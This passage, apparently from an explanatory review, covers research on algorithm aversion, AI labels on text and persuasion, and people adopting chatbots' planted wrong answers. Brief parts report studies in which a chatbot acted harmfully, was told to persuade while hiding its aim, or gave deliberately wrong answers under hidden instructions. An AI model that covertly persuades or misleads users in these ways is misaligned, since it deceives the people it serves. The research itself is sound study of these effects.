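| Airline passengers, human is oneself (larger experiment) | 3.75, then 3.34 | 2.92, then 2.78 |
| Students, human is another person | 3.30, then 2.86 | 3.11, then 2.79 |

When the human forecaster was someone other than the participant, confidence in the model fell by 0.44 points and confidence in the human by 0.32. This gap is much smaller than in the other two rows, so part of the leniency towards humans in this research is leniency towards oneself. Seeing both forecasters still lowered the model's share of bets by about 24 points in this experiment, on the same assumption as before. The human's errors were also larger than the model's, so participants who treated the two equally would have lost more confidence in the human.

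Confidence does not fully explain the choices. People who had seen the model perform were about as confident in it as in the human, yet most of them bet on the human. In general, people picked the model only if they were more confident in it, and most of those who were equally confident in both picked the human.

### A small amount of control

People who dislike an algorithm because they know it will sometimes be wrong might accept it if they can step in when they suspect an error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants knew from the start that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, 32 per cent chose the model. The share rose to 76 per cent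 among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73 per cent among those who could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could not change them, 47 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 71 per cent of those who could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent by up to 5, and 68 per cent by up to 2. A change of 2 percentiles hardly affects a forecast that is typically wrong by 17, and people with this limit changed forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They still made smaller errors and earned more than the group with no control, because more of them used the model.

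In a third experiment, people tried a method before choosing one for another round. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to use it again after seeing their results.

Dietvorst and colleagues mention a further study in which people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. People seem to dislike handing a decision over completely, whether to a person or a machine. The experiments therefore show how to get people to use a good model, but they don't show that people's reluctance was about machines in particular.

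### The opposite result

Logg and colleagues used the judge-adviser procedure instead of a bet. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. The advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses and almost exactly right, since he weighed 164 pounds. Some people read that it was the average of other participants' estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm. People gave the advice more weight when they read the word "algorithm", and did so again in later experiments:

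| Task | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in the next music chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another on a date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with one other participant as the human adviser | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The result surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, many from the main professional society for the study of judgement, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

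The two groups of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was. In Dietvorst's experiments, the participants who did no practice rounds didn't learn this either, and they either preferred the model or were about evenly split. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without practice rounds, 88 per cent of people chose the model over another participant, and 66 per cent chose it over themselves. They point out that other researchers had cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms, when it had shown that people lose confidence in them after seeing errors.

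The conflict with Önkal's result is harder to resolve, because her participants also judged the advice by its label. The most obvious difference is that Önkal's human adviser was an expert, while Logg's were mostly other members of the public. People may rank a vaguely described algorithm above strangers and below an expert, which would be sensible if they knew nothing else. Neither experiment could test this, because neither varied both the human's expertise and whether the advice was said to come from a machine.

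People who favoured algorithms could still rely on them too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people. By the benchmark that Logg and colleagues used, participants should have averaged their own guess with the person's, a weight of 0.5, and replaced it with the algorithm's, a weight of 1. They gave the advice weights of 0.24 and 0.34, under-using the person's by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66.

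Logg and colleagues gave 70 professionals in American national security and 301 members of the public the photograph task and three forecasting questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave little weight to any advice. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as coming from people, but the public did better when it was labelled as an algorithm's, because they gave it more weight.

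This resembles the clinicians' rejection of Meehl's formulas, and supports the suspicion that they rejected them partly because they trusted their own judgement over anyone else's. But the evidence is thin. Only 61 professionals completed all four tasks, and the forecasts concerned just three events, so one unlucky piece of advice could change the accuracy scores considerably.

### What people believe about machines

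People may have these reactions because they expect machines to be perfect, think machines cannot learn, consider them objective, or believe they overlook what is special about a case. The experiments support these four explanations to different degrees.

Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for one of the two versions of the demand for perfection, in which people choose a human because a human might get a case exactly right, while an algorithm is bound to be slightly off. In every group they asked, people thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction. In the larger airline experiment, some participants expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would. Among them, 63 per cent of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

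Dzindolet's explanation is that people expect so much of a machine that its mistakes shock them. Expectations were certainly unrealistic in the airline task. People with no experience of it thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had watched the model expected 15, when the true figure was 6. But inexperienced people also expected about 17 exact answers from themselves, and those who had practised expected about 8, when the true figure was about 2. Experience halved both expectations, yet it reduced confidence mainly in the model. Surprise also poorly explains the follow-up experiment, in which two-thirds of one group rejected a model whose average error they had known all along. Surprise probably contributes to aversion, but something else must make people react differently to the same disappointment in a model and in themselves.

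People may be averse to algorithms partly because they believe machines cannot learn. A person who makes a mistake may do better next time, whereas a fixed formula will repeat it. Participants in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, with averages of about 3.6 to 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. This was a bad reason to choose the human in those experiments, because participants got no feedback during the forecasts that counted and so could not learn from them. The ratings were also exploratory and were collected after participants had chosen, when they may have been looking for ways to justify their choice. A proper test would be to tell some people that an algorithm is fixed and others that the same algorithm learns.

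Algorithms may sometimes start with an advantage because people think of them as objective. Dijkstra's participants had rated an expert system as more objective than a person who gave the same arguments. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo and colleagues reported that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and that presenting a task as more objective increased their trust in algorithms.

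Logg's dating experiment seems to contradict it, because people gave the algorithm more weight even when judging romantic attraction. But participants were predicting how another person would rate a date on a scale from 1 to 100, rather than asking whom they themselves should love, and predicting a rating turns a matter of taste into something like a measurement.

Difficulty also affects how much people rely on algorithms. In experiments from 2021, people counted the figures in photographs of crowds, with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or from the average of other people's guesses. As the counting became harder, they relied more on the algorithm relative to other people's guesses. Objectivity cannot explain the change, because counting 500 people is as objective as counting 15. They probably thought that a computer's advantage over the human eye grows with the number of things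 to count.

The last belief, that machines overlook individual differences, is one that patients now share with the clinicians who had long objected that statistics describe groups. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that people were reluctant to use medical AI even when it was as accurate as a human doctor, because they thought it would overlook what was unique about them. The reluctance disappeared when the AI's care was presented as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. Changing the patient should have made no difference if people had simply thought the AI incompetent.

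In the 2015 experiments, participants rated humans as better than the model at treating each student individually (3.60 on the same scale in one experiment), but for American states they saw little difference or slightly favoured the model (2.94 and 2.89). Seeing the model err made them less willing to use it in both tasks. A belief that machines neglect individuals can therefore explain why people avoid an algorithm for their own health before it has made a mistake, but not why they abandon one that ranks states by air traffic.

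### When one AI behaves badly

A person who loses confidence in one forecasting model may also think less of other machines. Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether one assistant's moral wrongdoing changes how people see others of its kind. In the first, with 720 participants, either a chatbot or a human assistant did something harmful. Participants then thought worse of the offender and of all chatbots or all human assistants, depending on which had offended. They judged that group more capable of acting immorally, less capable of acting well, and less deserving of moral concern. The effect was about as strong for human assistants as for chatbots.

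In the second experiment, 684 participants read about a named offender described only as an AI or a human. Bad behaviour by the AI still lowered their opinion of other AIs, but bad behaviour by the human no longer lowered their opinion of other humans. People may see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. But most people have also met thousands of humans and few AIs, so one bad human may affect their opinion of the group less.

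Generalising in this way may even be reasonable for AI systems built on the same model, since they can share faults in a way that two human assistants do not. The experiments measured moral opinions and did not test whether people then rejected accurate advice from other AIs. If people do reject such advice, the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues observed could spread beyond the algorithm that made the mistakes.

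### Where aversion and appreciation appear

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to reconcile the two literatures in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task doesn't seem to require attention to them as individuals. On average, people preferred AI by d = 0.27 when both conditions held and preferred humans by d = 0.50 in all other settings.

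According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and sorting large data sets, but resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Lu attributes the resistance to a wish to be seen as unique, the explanation Longoni and colleagues had given for medicine.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the averages for all four combinations after the removal of eight extreme results. A positive number means that people preferred AI:

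| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Where AI seems more capable, the need for personal treatment is associated with a shift of 0.70, from mild preference to clear aversion. The need makes little difference where AI seems less capable, which is close to common sense, since few people want the adviser they think is worse. The top-right cell is the most informative because people there turn down a source they apparently consider better, but it rests on only 27 effect sizes from 14 samples, the fewest of the four cells.

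Qin and colleagues also tested whether simpler distinctions would predict people's preferences as well. They had 13 people rate how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of 93 decision contexts involved. None of the combinations they tried with these ratings significantly predicted a preference for AI. In contexts that called for a lot of reasoning and little personal treatment, people still slightly preferred humans (d = −0.20). This is evidence against a broad version of the objectivity explanation, but it is not an exact test of what Castelo and colleagues proposed, because a task can demand reasoning without having a definite right answer.

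Preference for AI was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, and when each participant judged only one source rather than both. It was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, which is another reason not to infer what people do from what they say. Preference was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Lu suggests that people who fear being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. But countries differ in many other ways, so these associations are weak evidence of why any one person accepts or rejects AI.

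Results also varied widely around the averages. Even in the favourable combination, 80 per cent of new results would be expected to fall between −0.14 and 0.67. If those results follow a bell curve, about one in five would still show a preference for humans. Tests for publication bias (the tendency for striking results to be published more easily) had mixed results for the three unfavourable combinations, so the exact size of the aversion is uncertain. The pattern remained when Qin and colleagues excluded the lower-quality half of the studies.

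The framework also classifies contexts rather than individual people, so it cannot show that the participants who thought AI more capable were the ones who preferred it. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided when they simply chose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, and many did not. An average preference close to zero can therefore come from people with strong and opposite preferences.

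The pooled analysis includes no articles dated later than 2022. The AI in it is mostly forecasting formulas, robots, automated recruiters and hypothetical medical systems, and people's ideas of what AI can do have changed since then. The framework can account for such changes because it depends on perceived capability. It can also explain the 2015 findings if seeing an algorithm err makes it seem less capable, which would move the same task from the favourable combination to an unfavourable one. But a theory that explains every shift in preference by a shift in perceived capability needs an independent measure of that perception, taken before people choose.

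### Remedies for aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, which is small by the usual convention. They divided the remedies into those that concern the person, the algorithm, or the setting in which the two interact. Changing the setting worked best, with an effect of 0.55. They recommend more research on telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, and on describing the task in more objective terms.

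The effect of 0.55 cannot simply be subtracted from the average aversion of 0.50 in the other meta-analysis, because the two figures come from different sets of studies. Still, the success of changes to the setting suggests that much of the aversion is shallow, since describing the task differently should not remove a settled objection to machines.

These remedies make people use algorithms more, which helps only when the algorithm is more accurate than they are. A message that thousands of others found a tool useful can promote a bad tool as easily as a good one. In the 2016 experiments, letting people adjust the model's forecasts by two percentiles improved their accuracy because the model was better than they were. If the model had been worse, the same control could have led them to make larger errors.

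## 2019 to 2026: the same claim labelled as human or as AI

In most of the forecasting experiments, people judged a number. As computers began to write fluent prose, researchers started testing whether readers believed ordinary text less when it was labelled "AI" rather than "human". Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with Airbnb host profiles, all written by real hosts. In the first experiment, 389 people rated the trustworthiness of ten hosts from 0 to 100. Some believed that the hosts had written the profiles, and others that an AI system had generated them from information the hosts supplied. The average rating was 66.64 in both groups.

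The source affected trust once readers thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. In the second experiment, people heard that AI had generated some of the profiles but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. That result proves little by itself, since disliking a profile may lead a reader to suspect that AI wrote it. The third experiment, with 208 people, avoided this problem by using profiles that earlier readers had judged either AI-like or human-like. Readers who believed that hosts had written all the profiles trusted hosts with AI-like profiles 1.8 points more than hosts with human-like ones. Other readers saw the AI-like profiles labelled as generated and the human-like ones labelled as regular, and they trusted hosts with AI-like profiles 2.5 points less. The difference between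 the two groups, about 4.4 points, is roughly a quarter of the spread of the ratings.

Jakesch and colleagues suggest that someone who meets only one kind of source has no reason to use the source as a clue. This fits the pooled research of Qin, Lu and colleagues, who found that AI did better when each participant judged one source rather than both. But seeing both sources cannot be essential, because some later experiments found large effects among people who saw only one label throughout.

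### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested the effect of labels on news headlines. In the first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. For each story, they saw either the original headline or one written by ChatGPT. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. The label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, and it lowered ratings about as much when applied to headlines written by people.

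That is a small effect. Labelling false headlines as false lowered their ratings by 0.56 points, and without any labels readers rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. Readers who saw no labels also rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, and the AI label lowered ratings by 0.21 points. Ruben and colleagues found the same combination with medical answers.

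The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, explored what readers thought the label meant. Some read that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style, some that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and some that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. Only the last definition produced a significant penalty, about the same size as the penalty among readers who saw the label without a definition. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise.

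Readers took the label to mean slightly less than "full automation". When asked what it normally means, they tended to agree that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale) but to disagree that it had chosen the topic (3.29). They seem to have imagined AI writing without an editor, a sensible reason for doubt if true. Altay and Gilardi think this is usually false of major news organisations, which tend to supervise their AI tools.

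In studies of news, the penalty for an AI label is usually small. Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 effects from 31 studies and found that the label slightly lowered the credibility of both the source and the text. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, an earlier meta-analysis of 30 experiments by Wang and Huang, also found a small loss of credibility. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when people had actually written the articles. Experiments that put a false AI label on a journalist's work may therefore overstate how much accurate labels reduce credibility.

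Most of these experiments recruited volunteers from online panels. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, who read an article about universal basic income in mid-2024. A note saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news, although the researchers had expected the explanation to make people more suspicious. Part of the drop may come from unfamiliarity, since about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

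### Too lenient towards people

When readers rate the same text lower with an AI label than with a human one, they may be too hard on AI or too easy on people. Telling these apart requires texts of known quality and a group of readers who see no label.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used reader comments on news stories from a collection in which annotators had marked logical fallacies, errors of reasoning that a reader can spot without knowing the subject. One comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal over the years, so people should stick to the tradition. Each of 505 Americans read a brief introduction to fallacies and then 32 comments, half of them fallacious, and rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5. Each participant saw either the same label on all 32 comments or no label, and at the end rated how much they trusted the commenter.

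| Label | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 on average, with little difference between labels. Readers therefore rated sound reasoning only about half a point higher than bad reasoning when they thought a person had written the comments, compared with about 1.3 points higher when they thought an AI had.

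Readers who saw the AI label did not mark down the sound comments, nor did they rate the fallacious ones lower than readers without a label did, which suggests that the label did not make them unfairly harsh. The human label did change judgements, and made them worse. Readers who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner, or six seconds less per comment, and were just as confident in their ratings. This suggests that readers scrutinised comments too little when they thought a person had written them. The three language models that judged the same comments hardly responded to the labels.

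The group without labels is a fair baseline only if we know whom those readers imagined as the author. If they suspected AI, their ratings would resemble those of the AI group. If they assumed a human author, as Altay and Gilardi think readers of headlines do, it is hard to see why the word "human" should raise a score by almost a full point. Readers may also have been charitable rather than careless. People often supply the missing step when a neighbour says something that doesn't quite follow, but they may not do this for a machine. Like carelessness, such charity would raise the scores of bad arguments but not those of good ones, though it would not obviously save time.

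The effect is also surprisingly large. The gap of 0.82 points between the human and AI labels is five times the gap that Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found between an AI label and no label on a scale of the same length. Half of the comments were fallacious, far more than most people would expect to meet, and the participants knew they were looking for fallacies. The result held among the 415 people who correctly remembered their label, but it needs repeating with other material.

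It also differs from the result for headlines, where the AI label lowered belief in both true and false claims. The materials may explain this. A careful reader can find a flaw in an argument but can't tell whether a headline about a strike is true just by reading it. If a label changes how closely people read, it can improve their judgement only when the mistake can be found in the text itself.

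### Why a label can lower credibility and leave influence intact

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a text changed people's minds, whereas the studies above asked people to rate a text. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some readers were told that the author was "an expert AI model", some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

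Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. It rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The increase was almost identical with the AI label and with no label. Here the labels did not significantly affect ratings of accuracy either, perhaps because both the AI and the human were presented as experts.

The finding is firmer for the comparison between the AI label and no label than for the one between the AI and human labels. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second comparison runs from 2.89 points in the human's favour to 0.80 in the AI's, so the AI label could be reducing a message's influence by more than a quarter. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who had not believed the label, the human's advantage grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants responded less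 to the AI expert than to the human one.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Just before that date, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 among people who saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it.

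The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98 per cent said so afterwards. The experiment is a good test of the legal notice but a poor test of whether people resist arguments from machines, because hardly anyone thought the bot was human.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions to defend a specific position and hide its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. People can evidently resist a chatbot when they learn someone has set it up to persuade them in secret. They might resist a human campaigner just as much after the same disclosure, but the experiment did not test this.

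Experiments that vary whether people believe they are talking to a person have given mixed results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work in which conversations were about equally persuasive either way. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes an experiment with 554 people in which talking to a language model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and did so more when participants thought they were talking to a human. It also reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, which found that AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective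 at changing what people said they intended to do.

In a single sample, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that an AI label reduced an article's perceived accuracy and people's interest in learning more, but not their support for universal basic income. The study had no control group that read nothing, so it is unclear whether the article persuaded anyone, and the label could not have reduced its influence if it had none.

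There is nevertheless good reason to expect the two measures to diverge. Suppose a message argues that a country should import medicines because the same pills cost less abroad. A reader can be convinced by this reasoning without trusting the writer, so a label should weaken only the part of the message's influence that rests on deference to the writer. Gallegos and colleagues also included evidence and expert endorsements in their messages, which gave readers someone other than the writer to believe. If this explanation is right, labels should matter more when a source simply states a fact or a figure.

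In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph persuades people because they take it as a record of something that happened. Once they learn that a computer made it, it gives them little reason to believe the claim, whereas an argument about the price of medicines is no weaker because a computer wrote it.

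Labels may also have no measurable effect on persuasion partly because their penalties on credibility are small. If a label makes a text 5 per cent less credible and its influence falls in proportion, a shift of 9.74 points shrinks by about half a point. Gallegos and colleagues had a margin of error of nearly two points, so they could not have detected a loss that small. The two findings are therefore compatible even if influence always falls in exact proportion to credibility.

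### Medicine and money

The AI label that Reis and colleagues tested on medical answers lowered ratings only modestly and had no clear effect on behaviour. This is surprising because patients usually cannot tell whether a medical answer is right, so the source ought to matter more to them than to readers of a policy argument.

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, about 300 people rated answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI's answers highly, even inaccurate ones. An AI label could still lower ratings, because the writing can raise an answer's rating by more than the label lowers it, as it did in the study by Ruben and colleagues. If the label lowers the ratings of good and bad answers equally, it doesn't help patients tell them apart.

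How people respond to a source depends partly on how it writes. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote advice for eight money problems in three styles: neutral and analytical, like an AI assistant; built around principles, like a certified financial planner; and chatty and based on personal experience, like a post in an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation for each problem were the same in all three styles. The 285 American participants saw the advice with a correct source label, a wrong one or none.

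Readers rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten questions, with differences of d = 0.20 to 0.47. They still rated it higher on eight of the ten when the texts had no labels, so the word "AI" alone did not explain the preference. Correct labels added little to the planner's advantage. Readers thought the AI's text was better in quality and better suited to the situation when it was wrongly labelled as the planner's than when it had no label (d = 0.47 for both).

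Readers noticed differences between the styles most when they believed an AI had written the advice. Under the AI label, they found the planner's style easier to read than the AI's (d = 0.49) and less likely to mislead (d = −0.47). Under the planner's label, they still noticed the difference in readability but few others. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes people more vigilant, while an expert label encourages them to defer. That agrees with what Nahar and colleagues found for fallacies, but the style comparisons were exploratory and split a small sample into smaller groups.

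*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), a second paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that labelling the advice as a planner's mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable, while the style of the advice affected how clear and safe it seemed. Style, label and type of decision together explained at most 15 per cent of the variation in ratings of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice.

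People preferred the planner's style, but they may not prefer what real planners write. An AI generated the AI-style text, and the researchers then wrote the other two versions by hand to match its content. They had to decide what a planner sounds like, and real planners may write less clearly. A company could also instruct a chatbot to write in the planner's style, and readers would then respond to signs of expertise that no longer indicated expertise.

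### A label that helped false posts

In one experiment in China, an AI label made people believe false claims more and accurate claims less. In spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were based on accurate scientific articles and four on rumours that scientists had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that it "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

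The researchers propose that Chinese readers associate AI with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, and with coldness, which hurts a good explanation. People with more negative views of AI marked down the accurate posts more heavily, and on food safety the notice raised their ratings of the false posts less. But the theory works only if readers thought mainly of AI's objectivity when judging the false posts and of its coldness when judging the true ones, and the experiment didn't test whether they did.

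A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their own reactions. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that a test group rated above 3.5 and false posts that it rated between 1.5 and 2.5. Less certain readers might rate both kinds of post closer to the middle, lowering the high ratings and raising the low ones, without having any special faith in AI. Testing false but convincing posts would distinguish the two explanations, because uncertainty should lower the ratings of those posts too.

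It is too early to generalise the result for false posts, which rests on four posts about two subjects. The notice that something "was detected" may also sound more official than an ordinary label. Altay and Gilardi tested more headlines on more people and found that the label hurt true and false claims about equally. Nahar and colleagues found that bad arguments benefited from a human label rather than an AI one. China's generally warmer attitudes to AI could explain the difference, but confirming that would require the same experiment in several countries. The finding that the label hurts accurate posts is better supported, because it matches the experiments on news in Britain and the United States.

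### The price of admitting that AI helped

Many texts are now written by people with help from AI, and labels on these texts affect what readers think of the author. In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the explanation as a loss of perceived legitimacy, meaning that using AI for the work seemed less proper. Trust fell less among people who liked AI or were confident in its accuracy.

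Readers can penalise a writer for using AI without doubting the writer's claims. Akpinar and colleagues describe a study by Irene Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally, whatever its label, but thought writers who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. A participant in the Airbnb experiments called AI-generated profiles "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

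Effort matters because readers also use a message to judge its sender. An apology shows that the sender cared enough to find the words, and it shows less if AI wrote it. In experiments on personal messages, readers thought people who had used AI to write thanks or apologies were less warm, but they did not mark people down in this way for boasts or accusations. A general dislike of AI would have lowered all four ratings. For a factual statement, such as a warning about ibuprofen, the sender's effort should matter only if readers think it affected accuracy.

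Akpinar and colleagues compared the effects of real and suspected AI use. Their 69 participants, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, read summaries of machine-learning papers. Each summary had one version written by the paper's authors, one edited by a language model, and one that the model wrote from the full paper. Readers were confident that they could tell the versions apart, but they could not do so reliably. They rated the edited versions highest, but their beliefs about who had written a summary affected how clear and credible they found it.

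A writer who lets a model edit her work gets a better text, but she may lose trust if she admits it. She will often escape suspicion if she says nothing, so disclosure rules that depend on honesty put honest writers at a disadvantage.

More specific labels may reduce that penalty. In the headline experiments, readers did not mark down articles when told that AI had only polished a journalist's text. Nahar's readers took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had supplied the ideas, and were as lenient towards that label as towards "human". Specific labels may help less with medical advice, because Reis and colleagues found that people marked it down even when the label named a physician alongside the AI.

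## 2023 to 2026: people and professionals who follow wrong answers from AI

Chatbot users already know that a machine is answering, so labeling its answers as AI-generated adds little information. They can avoid following a wrong answer only if they notice that it is wrong. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often people notice, usually with AI systems whose mistakes the researchers planned or knew about in advance.

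Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. The questions were the kind that tempt people into a quick mistake. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, but people tend to think of ten cents first.

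In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven questions in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a ChatGPT window they could use if they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. The people with access to ChatGPT consulted it on a little over half of the questions.

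| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people who had access to it were more confident in their answers than people who did not (77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3). Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the rest.

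Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. The experiments measured people's answers but could not measure how much they thought. Shaw and Nave count every case in which someone consults the chatbot and gives its wrong answer as surrender. That includes a person who studied the explanation and found it convincing, and one who had already settled on ten cents and only wanted confirmation.

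### What the 73 and 80 per cent figures measure

In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw said that people adopted the chatbot's wrong answers over 80 per cent of the time. The paper's figure is 79.8 per cent, from the first experiment. Other accounts give 73 per cent, the figure for all three experiments together. In the rest of the cases in the three experiments, people rejected the wrong answer and either found the right one (19.7 per cent of all cases) or made a different mistake (7.1 per cent).

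Both figures cover only questions where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. If we include the questions where they did not consult it, people in the first experiment adopted its wrong answer about 42 per cent of the time.

Even that overstates how often the chatbot misled them. People working alone got 54 per cent of the questions wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer. The drop in accuracy gives a better estimate. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all the questions on which the chatbot was wrong, and people consulted it on 52.8 per cent of those questions. If the chatbot made no difference to the rest, every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer right answers (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By the same method, when the chatbot was right, every 100 consultations led to about 46 more right answers.

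People averaged about 51 per cent correct with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, compared with 46 per cent without one. On these figures, a chatbot that was right only 36 per cent of the time would have left them no worse off. The threshold is that low because people often make the same mistakes without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when a system is more accurate than its user. ChatGPT without hidden instructions seldom gets such puzzles wrong, so participants who had used it before had reason to trust it. The experiment shows how much accuracy people lose when a normally reliable source fails without warning, but it doesn't show that they were foolish to rely on it.

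### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. The deadline made them less accurate, but they adopted the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as participants with unlimited time (72.3 per cent, compared with 74.6).

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether pay and feedback would help people reject the chatbot's wrong answers. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more suspicious in general.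 Because the same group received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

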